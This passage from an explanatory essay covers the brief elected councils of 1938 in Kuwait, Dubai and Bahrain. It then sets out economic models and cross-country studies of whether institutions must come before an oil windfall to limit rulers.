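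The pearl slump would have weakened the merchants even if no company had drilled in the Gulf. But without the oil concessions, the rulers would have become poorer too, and might have needed the merchants' remaining money even more.

### Kuwait's elected council

Drillers struck a giant oil field at Burgan, in southern Kuwait, in February 1938. By then a group of merchants had formed an opposition party, the National Bloc. They complained of corrupt courts, poor schools and the way the ruler, Ahmad, shared out state revenue. Some of the ruling family, led by Ahmad's cousin Abdullah al-Salim, agreed with them. The merchants and these relatives had asked Ahmad to pay for public services, but he answered that tradition did not make this his job. Anger grew after his men flogged Muhammad al-Barrak, a taxi driver who had led a strike and criticised Ahmad in public.

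In April, Iraqi newspapers began printing the opposition's demands. This worried Britain, because Iraq claimed Kuwait. In June the senior British official in the Gulf, Trenchard Fowle, advised Ahmad to appoint an advisory council, hoping that a small concession would satisfy the opposition. His letter leaked, and Kuwaitis took it as British support for a larger concession. On 28 June three merchants handed Ahmad a demand for a council with real power. Cecil, drawing on British reports, writes that 150 heads of leading families met that night and elected 14 members. Alebrahim also gives a higher count of 320 voters. The electorate was small by either count, and all the men it chose were Sunni Arabs. Abdullah al-Salim became the council's president.

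In July the council wrote a law of five articles, which Ahmad signed after several delays. The first article declared the nation, through its elected representatives, to be the source of all authority. The others gave the council the power to pass laws on the budget, justice, public security and education, required its consent for any treaty or concession, and let it act as a court of appeal until the country had one. The council's president held executive authority. The law gave an elected body formal control of Kuwait's budget and any new oil agreement eight years before the first tanker left. The council's minutes, which Alebrahim studied, show that it did make decisions independently of the ruler.

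The council quickly abolished the pearl tax, cancelled monopolies, set up a police force, replaced corrupt officials and opened three schools, one of them for girls. The tax cuts benefited the merchants who dominated the council, but many other Kuwaitis gained from the schools and from being allowed to open shops in trades the ruling family had kept for itself.

The council had much less success in gaining control of the oil money. Britain recognised it as part of the government but insisted that Ahmad was still the ruler and that it would deal only with him. The July law gave the council control of state revenue, but payments for oil and air rights still went through Ahmad. According to the Qatar Digital Library, Britain began to back him again when the council took an interest in oil. Cecil puts more weight on Britain's fear that the council would turn to Iraq. Both motives gave Britain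 reason to prefer a single ruler who depended on it to an elected body that might not.

### How the council fell

In August the council seized a large share of Ahmad's weapons and demanded that he dismiss his private secretary, Mulla Saleh, whom it accused of plotting against it. Ahmad threatened to abdicate. The British agent in Kuwait, Gerald de Gaury, arranged a compromise under which the secretary went on "long leave" but Ahmad remained in charge of the arsenal.

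The council then lost one group of potential supporters after another. Kuwait's Shia residents, many of Iranian origin, had no seat on it, and the secretary had been their main link to the government. In September thousands, mostly Shia, applied for British nationality, and the council threatened to deport anyone who did so. Fowle suggested giving the Shia a single seat, since one member could not change the council's decisions, but the council refused. It also voted to stop the annual payments to the Bedouin tribes, which Ahmad continued with his own money. Merchants who had lost their monopolies turned against the council, and so did the villagers of Qasour, whom it had threatened to punish for hiding bad tomatoes in the baskets they sold in town.

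In mid-December Ahmad decided to dissolve the council. Its members and their followers barricaded themselves in the citadel. De Gaury called this an "elementary military mistake", because it left the rest of the town to the ruler. Bedouin fighters and armed villagers came to support Ahmad. Both sides agreed to arbitration, and Ahmad asked that it take place inside the citadel. Once the council accepted, his men occupied the building. The arbitrators then announced a new election and said that Ahmad would have a veto over the next council's decisions.

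About 400 men voted in late December for a council of 20, and most of the old members won their seats back. Ahmad offered the new council a constitution that cancelled the first council's laws and limited it to giving advice. The members refused it, and some went to Baghdad for help. Ahmad dissolved the council on 7 March 1939. Three days later the police shot dead one of the council's supporters in a clash, and the government executed a man who had called on Kuwaitis to resist until the Iraqi army came. Ahmad imprisoned or banished other opponents and replaced the council with one he appointed himself. An official in London had called the December outcome a "favourable result".

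### Dubai and Bahrain

In Dubai the trouble began with a dispute over the taxi business, in which the ruler's son had a near-monopoly. In May 1938 the son and 30 armed men attacked a car belonging to Mana bin Rashid, the ruler's cousin, who had started a rival service. The wider grievances were like those in Kuwait. The ruler, Said bin Maktoum, had grown rich on oil and air agreements while the pearl trade collapsed, and he had stopped consulting his relatives and the merchants. They also resented his support for British action against arms smuggling and slavery, so their movement was not liberal in every respect.

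By October the opposition held one side of Dubai's creek and Said held the other. The British official Hugh Weightman mediated aboard a warship, and the two sides agreed on a council of 15 with authority over all the state's income and spending. The ruler would preside, carry out the majority's decisions and receive one-eighth of the revenue. But here too Britain dealt only with the ruler, and it still made its payments through him.

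The Dubai council cut import duties, opened three schools and set up free clinics. It also gave posts to its members' relatives and friends. In Weightman's words, people came to feel that "a board of despotism" had replaced a single despot. In late March 1939 Said's son was due to marry, and custom forbade violence during a wedding. The council let armed tribesmen cross the creek for the festivities, and the tribesmen seized its side of the town for Said within minutes. They killed Mana's brother, another leader of the council.

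Mana escaped to nearby Sharjah. Leaving had once been a way to put pressure on a ruler, but it gave Mana little leverage over Said, who confiscated his property and pressed the neighbouring sheikhs to turn him away. Several did. In January 1940 Mana sent 200 men to attack Dubai, and they lost. Britain then banished him and his followers, who moved to Bombay. All of this happened well before Dubai began exporting oil in 1969.

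Bahrain had exported oil since 1934, and British officials already ran much of its government. In October 1938 Sunni and Shia notables overcame a long rivalry and issued joint demands, including an elected council like Kuwait's. The ruler, Hamad bin Isa, acted quickly to divide them. The Shia majority's main grievance was the Shia religious courts, so he dismissed several of their judges and agreed to bring in trained lawyers to write a legal code. The movement lost much of its support. In November the government arrested some of the movement's leaders, and Bahrain got no council.

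### Were there checks to lose?

Before they exported oil, Kuwait and Dubai had informal checks on their rulers for generations, and both briefly had elected councils with formal power over revenue. The comparison with Norway is often shortened to say that oil money reached Gulf rulers who had never faced any limits, which is wrong for these two.

A defender of the order claim can correctly reply that the councils were gone before the large sums arrived, so the order of events was still the opposite of Norway's. But if the councils fell partly because of oil, then the expectation of a windfall and the modest early payments damaged checks before the windfall itself. Someone who wants checks in place "before" the money would then have to count from the first contracts, which in Kuwait means from 1934 rather than 1946.

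It is also doubtful that oil money decided the outcome. Ahmad used his own funds to keep the Bedouin loyal, and some of that money may have come from the concession. But he also had the arsenal, British recognition and the support of people the council had insulted. Alebrahim argues that historians have paid too much attention to sheikhs and merchants and too little to the Bedouin, villagers and Shia who made the difference. In Dubai, Said used tribesmen and the occasion of a wedding to defeat the council.

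The councils were also new and narrowly based. Kuwait's first council lasted less than six months and represented a few hundred men at most. By 1969, all Norwegian adults had long been able to vote for their parliament. When a check begins matters less than how many people would defend it, and in December 1938 too few Kuwaitis were ready to defend the council.

The 1938 movement itself ended one informal check on Kuwait's ruler, the possibility that his relatives would side with the merchants. Until then he had relied as little as possible on his family, which gave discontented cousins a reason to seek allies outside it. In *All in the Family* (1999), the political scientist Michael Herb argues that the Al Sabah family learned from the crisis to stay united. Relatives took over the main government departments, and other Gulf dynasties later did the same. Family members who share the ministries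 can settle disputes in private, and all of them stand to lose if the monarchy falls.

### Wealth in place of power

Large oil revenues arrived in Kuwait after exports began in 1946, and in Qatar after 1949. In the best-known account, *State formation and oil* (Crystal, 1990), the merchants then withdrew from formal politics in a tacit "trade of wealth for formal power". The ruler no longer needed their taxes, but he wanted peace with the group that had challenged him in 1938. He could offer them import business, state contracts and high prices for land, and the ruling family largely left trade to them. In return, they stopped demanding a share in government.

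Crystal argues that these monarchies survived because of oil, although sudden wealth might be expected to destabilize a traditional monarchy. She adds that oil interrupted political changes already under way (Crystal 1990, *Conclusion*), which fits what happened in 1938. This does not show that Kuwait would have become a democracy without oil. The council had fallen before oil exports began, and Iraq or Britain might have prevented another.

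Crystal's comparison of Kuwait and Qatar is more useful for the order claim. Oil led to similar policies in both, but Qatar had little trade apart from pearls and its merchants were weak (Crystal 1990, *Qatar*). After oil, Qatar's ruler dominated the merchants far more thoroughly than Kuwait's ruler dominated his, but had more trouble with his own large family. So the strength of groups before the windfall affected the terms they got afterwards, even where they could not keep a formal share of power. However, two countries are too few to prove this, and they differed in other ways.

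In a doctoral thesis on Kuwaiti merchants, Nosova treats their agreement to keep business and politics apart as something of a myth. She finds that they remained politically active and used parliament to protect their interests. Businessmen hold high government posts in Oman and the Emirates, but the ruling families of Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain leave them little political influence. Bahrain's merchants already depended on the ruler's goodwill before oil. A wealthy minority may therefore keep some access to power, but access through a post or a friendship lasts only as long as the ruler allows it.

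### Why Kuwait got a parliament

Abdullah al-Salim, who had presided over the 1938 council, succeeded Ahmad in 1950 and approved a constitution with an elected assembly in 1962. His role in the 1938 movement may well have influenced that decision, which could be read as the movement's eventual victory.

In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), Herb explains Kuwait's elected assembly mainly by the threat from Iraq. Kuwait became independent on 19 June 1961, and within a week Iraq's prime minister, Abd al-Karim Qasim, claimed it as Iraqi territory. British troops landed, and an Arab League force later replaced them. The Soviet Union blocked Kuwait's application to join the United Nations. Herb argues that the emir needed his people's loyalty and needed other countries to see Kuwait as a nation rather than a family with an oilfield. Kuwaitis elected an assembly to help write the constitution by the end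 of 1961.

Dubai had strong merchants and an elected council in the late 1930s, but no neighbour with a large army tried to annex it at independence, and it never got a parliament like Kuwait's. This rough comparison favours Herb's explanation over one based on merchants alone. Bahrain fits less well. Iran had claimed it until 1970, and it elected a parliament soon after independence, but the parliament lasted less than two years. According to Nosova, Crystal sees a domestic motive as well, arguing that Kuwait's rulers used parliament to bring in other groups and counterbalance the merchants.

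Herb's explanation is a problem for the strong form of the order claim, because Kuwait acquired its most important check, the National Assembly, well after the oil money began to flow, and did so because of a foreign threat. The assembly had real power. It had 50 elected members, alongside ministers who also had votes. Members could question ministers, vote them out of office, and override the emir's veto with a two-thirds majority. For years they blocked a plan to let foreign companies develop Kuwait's northern oilfields. In January 2006 the assembly voted to remove a new emir who was too ill to rule, although the ruling family had already largely settled on his replacement.

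But the assembly could not choose the prime minister, who always came from the ruling family, or stop the emir from suspending it. Emirs suspended it from 1976 to 1981 and from 1986 to 1992. Elections resumed in 1992, after Iraq's invasion and the war to expel its forces, during which the emir had again needed support at home and abroad.

On 10 May 2024, a few weeks after an election, Kuwait's emir, Mishal al-Ahmad, dissolved the assembly and suspended several articles of the constitution for up to four years. He and his cabinet took over the assembly's powers. He accused members of abusing democracy and interfering with his rights, including the choice of a crown prince. The assembly had existed for 61 years, with interruptions, but its age did not protect it from a ruler who controlled the army, the police and the oil income.

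### Parliaments and councils elsewhere in the Gulf

Bahrain adopted a constitution in 1973 and elected 30 members of a National Assembly that December, with only men voting. The assembly refused to accept a state security law that let the government hold people for up to three years without trial, and the emir dissolved it in August 1975. Kuwait's council of 1938 had also ended when it tried to refuse the ruler something he wanted. Bahrain did not have another elected parliament until 2002. Since then, an elected chamber has shared its powers with an appointed chamber of the same size.

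In Saudi Arabia the king appoints all 150 members of the Shura Council, which began work in 1993. It reviews laws and questions officials, but the king does not have to follow its advice. The Federal National Council in the Emirates has 40 members. The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half of them, and since 2006 the rulers have also chosen which citizens may vote for the other half. That electorate has grown from fewer than 7,000 people to almost 400,000, but the council still cannot block laws.

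Qatar briefly went further than these two. Its only Shura Council election, in October 2021, filled 30 of the 45 seats. The rules excluded many people whose families had not settled in Qatar before 1930, and members of the large Al Murra tribe protested. The emir later proposed going back to appointing all 45 members, saying that electoral competition had set families and tribes against one another. According to the official results, about 91 percent of voters approved the change in a 2024 referendum. The referendum shows how easily a ruler can take back an election he granted, but it is weak evidence of what Qataris would choose in a free debate, because few people campaigned openly against the proposal.

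### Sharing wealth without power

Gulf governments share much of their oil wealth through jobs. About four in five employed Kuwaitis work for the state, usually for higher pay and shorter hours than they would get in a private firm. Kuwait also gives married couples a house or a plot of land with an interest-free building loan, though many wait more than ten years for it. Cheap fuel, water and electricity help everyone, especially people with large houses and several cars. Rulers sometimes hand out cash too. In early 2011, as protests spread across the Arab world, Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on jobs, housing and benefits.

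Rulers who cannot lose an election still have reasons to be generous. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had slightly over $8,000 of resource rent per person a year from 1995 to 2014, and the same autocrats had ruled both since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of children fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. (The paper calls the Omani figures child mortality and the others infant mortality, so the levels may not match exactly, but the difference is far too large for that to explain.)

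Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers had more to fear. Oman faced a left-wing rebellion in its southern province of Dhofar from the mid-1960s, and Qaboos overthrew his father, the sultan, during the fighting in 1970. In their account, rulers with oil will provide broad welfare when an organised movement with popular support threatens to take over the central government. Oil money lets them pay for both soldiers and schools, while a poorer state has to choose. Separatists do not have the same effect, because better welfare will not satisfy people who want their own country.

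Eibl and Hertog then tested this across countries, comparing oil states that faced such threats with similar ones that did not. Secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the threatened states in the 15 years after the threat began, though the results for primary schools were mixed. On this account, much of the wealth that rulers share is meant to keep them in power. It also suggests that people without a vote can have some influence over a windfall, as long as the ruler believes they might overthrow him.

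Oil wealth per citizen may matter as well. Cammett, Diwan and Leber (2019) argue in *Is Oil Wealth Good or Bad for Private Sector Development?* that very rich Gulf states can give citizens so much that few would risk a rebellion, which also makes it safer for rulers to let private business grow. In larger countries such as Algeria and Iraq, the same oil wealth must be divided among many more people. But wealth per person cannot be enough to explain the difference, since Equatorial Guinea had about as much as Oman. Cammett and colleagues think that pre-oil political settlements also mattered, because they made a ruler's promise to share the wealth more believable.

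### Who is left out, and what citizens can do

Most residents of Kuwait, Qatar and the Emirates are foreigners, and they get little of this. Many do gain from oil, because they earn far more than they could at home, and some send much of it to their families. But their right to stay usually depends on a job, and few can ever become citizens. Nosova notes that insecure foreign workers have no economic leverage over the state. Their presence also reduces citizens' leverage, since a strike by Kuwaitis or Qataris in private firms would stop little of the economy. Nor can a Qatari civil servant hurt the ruler by leaving, as pearl merchants could by taking their crews elsewhere, because the state would save a salary.

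Citizenship is therefore valuable, and rulers can take it away. Since 2024 Kuwait's government has stripped tens of thousands of people of their nationality, including many women who gained it through marriage. It says it is correcting fraud and errors, and it has let some of the women keep certain benefits. With the assembly closed, no elected body can examine these decisions, and Kuwaiti courts have generally treated nationality as a matter for the government.

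When rulers reduce benefits, citizens can complain or, at some risk, protest, and a ruler who is worried enough sometimes changes course. Saudi Arabia cut allowances for civil servants in September 2016, and the king restored them in April 2017 after complaints spread online and activists called for demonstrations. But when oil prices fell in 2020, the government ended a monthly cost-of-living payment and raised value-added tax from 5 to 15 percent. Saudis had no vote on either decision, and the higher tax remained after oil prices recovered.

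Kuwaitis could once respond to government decisions by voting in a new assembly. The government raised petrol prices sharply in August 2016, and members of the assembly demanded to question ministers about it. The emir dissolved the assembly in October and called an election, as the constitution then required. In November voters removed more than half of the sitting members, and opposition candidates and their allies won nearly half of the 50 elected seats.

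## Why might it matter whether checks come before the money?

When Kuwait's emir closed the National Assembly in 2024, he did not need it to approve any taxes. Control of the state was worth far more to him than it had been to his great-grandfather Mubarak in 1910, and he had more money to spend on keeping it. He could also suspend any rule about how to divide that money. Political scientists and economists have built a theory on each of these facts.

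### The tax bargain

In the oldest theory, a ruler needs money, usually for a war. He can try to seize it, but people hide their property, move it or fight back. Getting their agreement is easier, so he calls together the people who have the money and lets them vote on taxes. In return they ask for a say in how he governs. He has to call them back when he needs money again, and in time the meeting becomes a parliament. A ruler with an oilfield can raise money without taxing them, so he doesn't have to give them a say in return.

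In *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?*, Ross (2004) gives the standard examples. Monarchs in early modern Europe gave up some authority to parliaments in exchange for new taxes, and the American war of independence began as a rebellion against British taxes. Ross also tested the idea with data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, and found that governments tended to become more democratic when taxes rose relative to the services people received, but not when taxes rose relative to incomes. Citizens of the Gulf monarchies, by contrast, get a great many services and pay very little for them.

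Who gains from the bargain depends on who can avoid the tax by leaving. In *A Note on Taxation, Development and Representative Government*, Bates and Lien (1985) modelled how particular parts of the private sector can win control over policy from a government that needs revenue, and why some can move their business elsewhere more easily than others. Mubarak gave way to Kuwait's pearl merchants, who could sail to Bahrain, but the indebted divers on their boats gained nothing because they could not leave.

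Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, argues that this account reverses the order of events. Representation emerged where the state was already strong, and it began as a legal obligation rather than a right. On this view, a ruler had to be able to make powerful people attend and pay taxes before a parliament could become permanent. Gulf rulers around 1900 could not do that. If Boucoyannis is right, the Gulf might have lacked strong parliaments even without oil.

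The bargain explains how a parliament starts, but it explains less clearly what happens to an existing parliament when the ruler stops needing the taxes it approves. The economic historians Douglass North and Robert Thomas argued in 1973 that silver and gold from the American colonies freed the Spanish crown from the Cortes, the Spanish parliament, while English kings still had to negotiate for money. The Cortes was centuries old when the silver arrived, so if they were right, a windfall weakened a check that came before it. That would count against the strong form of the claim that order matters. But silver was never most of the crown's income, and Philip II still had to ask the Cortes for a large new tax in 1590.

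The usual reply is that voters in a democracy keep their power even when their taxes matter less. A Spanish king did not owe his throne to the Cortes, so he had little reason to listen to it once he had enough money of his own. A Norwegian prime minister can govern only while parliament tolerates the government, and members of parliament need votes however little tax the voters pay.

In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) define the winning coalition as the smallest group whose support a leader needs to stay in power. A leader with a small coalition can reward each supporter privately at everyone else's expense. When the coalition is half the electorate, private rewards have to be divided among too many people, and policies that benefit everybody become the better way to keep support. Oil gives a leader more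 to hand out, but it does not by itself reduce the number of votes needed to win.

The reply is plausible, but Norway is a poor test of it because Norwegians never stopped paying taxes. Kuwait's assembly was in a weaker position than either parliament. The emir did not depend on it for taxes, and it could not choose the prime minister.

### What holding office is worth

Oil also makes holding power more rewarding and helps pay for keeping it. Robinson, Torvik and Verdier modelled this argument in *Political Foundations of the Resource Curse* (2005; journal version 2006). In their model, a politician controls the state's income from a resource and faces an election between two periods. He decides how much of the resource to extract before the election and how much to leave. He can keep the income or spend it on public jobs for his supporters.

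Voters in the model do not believe promises of cash after the election, since the winner would rather keep the money. They do believe in a job that they already have. The politician cares to some extent about his own group and will keep its members on, but his rival would fire them. Everyone he hires therefore has a personal reason to vote for him. Without any such jobs his chance of winning is one half. With them it is

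Π = 1/2 + kG,

where G is the number of people he hires and k is how much each job improves his chances. (In the paper, k combines several terms, including how much it costs a worker to be fired.)

If the price of oil rises and is expected to stay high, winning the election is worth more to the incumbent because he expects to control more money afterwards. He hires more public employees, which makes him harder to remove. Those employees would have produced more in private firms, and if there are enough of them, the country ends up poorer despite its extra oil income. A price rise that ends before the election has the opposite effect. The incumbent sells more oil while the price is high, which leaves less to control afterwards, so he hires fewer people.

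Checks work in this model by making k smaller or by stopping the politician from choosing whom to hire. If the law requires the state to hire on merit and somebody enforces it, he can't win support by handing out jobs, and a higher oil price simply makes the country richer. Robinson and colleagues also modeled a dictator, who needs fewer supporters than an elected politician but gains just as much chance of survival from each extra job.

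The evidence in the paper comes mostly from case studies. In copper-rich Zambia, President Kenneth Kaunda banned other parties in 1972. Public employment grew by 7.2 percent a year between 1966 and 1980, while private employment shrank by 6.2 percent a year. By 1985 the ruling party was filling more than 40,000 local offices in the capital alone. In Trinidad and Tobago the government's share of formal employment reached 50 percent during the oil boom. But hiring is not always patronage. Norway's Labour government also hired many public employees in the 1970s, and it lost the 1981 election.

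Robinson and colleagues describe the extraction of Norway's oil and the allocation of its rents as "completely depoliticized". This goes too far, because Norwegian parties bargain over oil money every autumn, though a minister can't easily use it to put supporters on the public payroll. In a follow-up note, Robinson, Torvik and Verdier (2014) acknowledged an error in one of the model's utility functions but showed that a much simpler model produces all the same results.

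*Power Struggles and the Natural Resource Curse* (Caselli 2006) starts from the same idea but makes a different prediction about how long rulers last. In its model, resource wealth leads to struggles for power, so the governing group cares less about the distant future and invests less in the country's development. In Robinson's model, politicians become more secure as oil gets more valuable. The Gulf dynasties fit Robinson's model better. Caselli's seems closer to Nigeria, where officers overthrew one another several times during the oil years.

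### Rules for dividing the money

Besley and Persson (2011) describe a check more exactly in *The Logic of Political Violence*. In their model, the population is divided into two equal groups, one of which holds power. The government receives revenue R from resources, aid or taxes. It spends G on public goods that benefit everyone and wL on an army of L soldiers paid a wage w, and hands out the rest.

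Institutions limit how unequally it can do this. For every dollar that goes to each member of the ruling group, the government must give σ dollars to each member of the other group, where σ lies between 0 and 1. Besley and Persson convert this into θ = σ/(1 + σ), which is the other group's share of all the money handed out. It runs from 0, where the rulers can keep everything, to one half, where they have to share equally. Each member of the ruling group then gets

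2(1 − θ)(R − G − wL),

and each member of the other group gets 2θ(R − G − wL). The 2 is there because each group is only half the population.

Now let a windfall leave 100 per head to hand out after paying for public goods and the army.

| Institutions | Each member of the ruling group | Each member of the other group | Gain from holding power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (θ = 0.1) | 180 | 20 | 160 |
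| Fairly strong (θ = 0.4) | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| Strongest possible (θ = 0.5) | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If the windfall doubles, the gain from holding power under weak institutions also doubles, to 320. When θ is one half, the gain stays at zero however large the windfall is, so nobody has a reason to fight over the government.

In the model, both sides choose how much to spend on armed force. When there is little to hand out relative to wages, neither side spends anything and power changes hands peacefully. Above a first threshold the government begins to repress its opponents. Above a second and higher one the opponents take up arms, and there is civil war. Stronger institutions raise both thresholds. The first is proportional to

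(1 − θ)/(1 − 2θ) − γ,

where γ is the opposition's chance of taking power if neither side uses force. If γ is one half, this expression equals 0.625 when θ is 0.1 and 2.5 when θ is 0.4. The country with fairly strong institutions can therefore receive four times as much before its government turns to repression, other things equal.

Besley and Persson checked this against data for 1950 to 2005. The 26 countries they counted as having strong institutions, including Norway, were free of both civil war and major purges in 93 percent of years, compared with 77 percent for the rest. That comparison alone proves little, because most of the 26 are also rich. So they looked at changes within countries after a natural disaster or a Cold War-era seat on the United Nations Security Council. Both tend to bring in foreign aid, and disasters also lower wages. Each made violence more likely, but only in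 countries with weak institutions.

Foreign aid is also a windfall, so this supports the idea that the same money has different effects under different rules. But aid is usually much smaller than Gulf oil income, and the test concerns violence rather than who holds power. The model also fits the Gulf monarchies badly in one respect. Apart from public goods, a ruler in the model gives the other group only what the rules require, but the rulers of Kuwait and Oman gave their citizens far more than any enforceable rule required, partly because they feared rebellion or needed loyalty.

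### Producing or grabbing

Mehlum, Moene and Torvik's *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), published five years before their study of Norway, models what resource income does to the rest of an economy. In the model, each entrepreneur in a country either runs a productive business or becomes a "grabber", who does nothing but try to get hold of resource income. A grabber could be a corrupt official, a political insider or a warlord.

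λ measures the quality of institutions as the amount of resource income a producer gets for every dollar a grabber gets. If λ is 0, grabbers take all the resource income. If λ is 1, producers and grabbers get the same amount, so nobody gains by closing a business to become a grabber. Good courts and honest officials raise λ toward 1 because they make it hard to get the money except through legitimate business.

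Producers also earn ordinary profits. Each producer's profit, π, is higher when there are more producers, because every modern firm adds to the demand for what the others sell. If all N entrepreneurs produce, each one earns π(N) plus an equal share, R/N, of the resource rent R. An entrepreneur who switched to grabbing would lose the profit but get 1/λ times as much of the rent as a producer. It is better to keep producing as long as

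π(N) + R/N ≥ R/(λN).

Multiplying both sides by N and rearranging gives the lowest value of λ at which everyone produces:

λ* = R/(R + Nπ(N)).

Grabbing starts when λ falls below λ*. Take a country where total profits from production, Nπ(N), are 80. With a rent of 20,

λ* = 20/(20 + 80) = 0.2.

If the rent rises to 80 and profits stay the same,

λ* = 80/(80 + 80) = 0.5.

A country with λ at 0.4 has good enough institutions for the smaller rent but not for the larger one. Suppose these figures are in millions of dollars and there are 100 entrepreneurs. With the smaller rent, a producer makes $800,000 in profit and $200,000 from the resource, or $1 million in all. The first grabber would get about $500,000, so nobody switches to grabbing. With the larger rent, a producer makes $1.6 million but the first grabber would get about $2 million, so it pays to abandon production even though the institutions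 haven't changed.

So larger windfalls require better institutions. As the rent grows, the threshold λ* approaches 1. Only a country where grabbers have no advantage is safe from a windfall of any size, which is worrying if AI produces a much larger windfall than oil has.

But λ* also depends on how much the country already produces. If profits are 320 instead of 80, a country with a rent of 80 needs an institutional quality of only 0.2. Norway had a large industrial economy when it found oil, while Kuwait's pearl trade had collapsed and its oil soon far outweighed the rest of its economy. By this formula, Kuwait needed much better institutions than Norway to get the same result. Part of Norway's advantage may therefore come from the industry it had before oil rather than from its parliament.

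Once grabbing has begun, more resource income makes the country poorer. The extra rent draws some entrepreneurs out of production and into grabbing. Demand falls, so the remaining producers earn less, and some of them switch to grabbing too. Production falls by more than the extra rent. Better institutions would reverse this, and would also raise the incomes of the remaining grabbers, because there would be fewer of them living off a richer economy. Above the threshold of institutional quality, everyone already produces, and further improvement has no effect on income.

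### The test on 42 countries

Mehlum and colleagues tested the idea on 42 countries whose resource exports were more than 10 percent of the economy. They compared each country's dependence on resources with its average economic growth per person from 1965 to 1990, then split the countries into two equal groups by the quality of their institutions.

| | Slope | Change in yearly growth for 10 points more resource dependence |
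|---|---|---|
| All 42 countries | −6.15 | −0.6 percentage points |
| 21 with worse institutions | −8.46 | −0.8 percentage points |
| 21 with better institutions | −0.92 (not significant) | −0.1 percentage points |

An extra 0.8 points of growth a year leaves income more than 20 percent higher after 25 years. In the half of countries with better institutions, resource dependence explained almost none of the differences in growth.

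They also ran a regression on 87 countries that took account of starting income, openness to trade and investment. The estimated effect of resources on growth was

−14.34 + 15.40 × (institutional quality),

where quality runs from 0 to 1. The effect reaches zero at about 0.93. Only 15 of the 87 countries had institutions that good, and Norway, at 0.96, was one of them. The bar was lower when they counted only minerals. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2005), in *Cursed by resources or institutions?*, put it at 0.60, which 33 countries met.

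The two tests give different results for countries in the middle. Gabon scored 0.54 and Venezuela 0.56, so both were in the better half of the 42 countries, where resources appeared to do no harm. But the regression implies that resources should still have slowed their growth considerably. Venezuela's income per person shrank by 0.84 percent a year. "Better institutions" in the simple comparison means only better than those of the other resource exporters, which is not a very high standard.

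The statistical evidence also has weaknesses. When Mehlum and colleagues left out African countries, the benefit of good institutions became smaller and was no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level. Growth could also be raising the institutional scores, because experts may rate a country's institutions more highly when its economy is doing well. In one version of the test, the rule of law scores date from 1982, long after the start of the growth they are meant to explain. Other researchers tried to avoid this problem by predicting institutional quality from a country's latitude and the share of its people who speak a European language, neither of which a boom could have changed much. They still found a strong effect. When they used the death rates of early European settlers instead, they had data for fewer countries and some of the results became insignificant.

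The model and the test both concern national income, not democracy, which is a more basic limitation for comparing Norway with the Gulf. The index combines ratings of the rule of law, the bureaucracy, corruption, the risk of expropriation and the risk that a government will break its contracts. It doesn't cover elections, and a ruler can protect property and honour contracts without holding elections he could lose. Gabon, a one-party state for most of the period, scored almost the same as Venezuela, a democracy. China scored slightly higher than either, and South Africa under apartheid scored 0.69.

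The 87 countries also included no Gulf monarchies. The results support the view that good institutions help a country get richer from its resources, but they don't show whether those institutions lead its rulers to share power.

### Does the order matter, or only the quality?

Only the tax bargain depends directly on order. It explains how checks arise, and a ruler who already has oil money doesn't need to grant them in exchange for taxes. The other models take institutions as given. In Mehlum and colleagues' model, a country with a high enough λ will avoid grabbing whether it built its courts a century or a year before the windfall. A country with weaker courts could even improve them during the boom and go back to producing. The same is true of θ in Besley and Persson's model and of merit hiring in Robinson's.

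To get from these models to the order claim, one has to add that a windfall makes checks harder to build afterwards. The figures from Besley and Persson's model give a reason to think so. Imagine that the ruling group has weak institutions (θ = 0.1) and is considering whether to accept equal sharing. If it expects to stay in power with probability p, weak institutions give each of its members an average of

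180p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 160p.

Equal sharing gives the rulers 100 for certain. This is the better choice for them if p is below one half, because they are then more likely to lose power than keep it and would need the protection. If p is above one half, they do better by keeping the weak rules. Doubling the windfall doubles the payoff from both options, so the cut-off stays at one half. But if the money also pays for soldiers and public jobs that raise p from 0.4 to 0.8, the rulers no longer have a reason to accept a check.

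Besley, Persson and Reynal-Querol (2016), in *Resilient leaders and institutional reform*, found some evidence for this in data on leaders since 1875. Countries were less likely to adopt strong limits on their executive if the leader eventually died in office, or if natural disasters had recently struck during the leader's time in power, both of which they treated as signs that a leader was hard to replace. The first sign is doubtful, since a leader may die in office precisely because he refused to accept any limits. That objection applies less to natural disasters.

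This helps explain Kuwait. Abdullah al-Salim had plenty of oil money when he approved the constitution in 1962, but Iraq had just claimed his country and he needed support, so his p had fallen, at least for a while. Having the oil money first made an elected assembly less likely but didn't rule one out.

The argument that order matters also requires that checks built earlier survive the windfall, and the theories are less reassuring on this point. An incumbent who gains more from holding power also gains more from getting rid of a court or parliament that limits it. Mehlum and colleagues suggest that bad institutions may be easier to dismantle than good ones. If so, a windfall does more damage in countries with weak institutions and then weakens those institutions further. Francesco Caselli and Andrea Tesei later looked for a similar split in data on political regimes.

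Older checks may have more people willing to defend them. *Democratic Values and Institutions* (Besley and Persson 2016) presents a model in which some citizens value limits on the executive enough to rebel if a ruler tries to remove them. The share of such citizens changes over time, and values and institutions affect each other. If living under working checks creates more of these citizens, an older parliament has some protection that a new one with the same legal powers lacks. But age alone is not enough to protect a parliament, as the closure of Kuwait's National Assembly showed.

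## What do statistical studies across countries find?

### Paying to stay in power

If good institutions protect a country from a windfall, the same windfall should do more political damage in some countries than in others. In *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, Caselli and Tesei (2016) modelled why this might happen and tested the model on 131 countries.

In the model, the state receives the same income A from natural resources in every period. The incumbent spends part of it, B, on staying in power and consumes the rest. B covers anything from buying votes and bribing journalists to show trials and banning parties. Somebody outside the government then decides whether to challenge the incumbent, and succeeds with probability

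p(B) = Ωe^(−δB).

Ω is the challenger's chance of winning a fair contest, and δ measures how effectively the incumbent's spending reduces that chance. Each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before, and no amount of money reduces it to zero. Caselli and Tesei count a country as a democracy if B is zero.

The incumbent also enjoys power for its own sake, which is worth Θ per period, and values a dollar in the next period at β dollars today. Spending on survival is worthwhile only if a dollar of it brings at least a dollar of expected future benefit. That happens when A is greater than

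A₀ = (1 − β(1 − Ω))/(βΩδ) − Θ.

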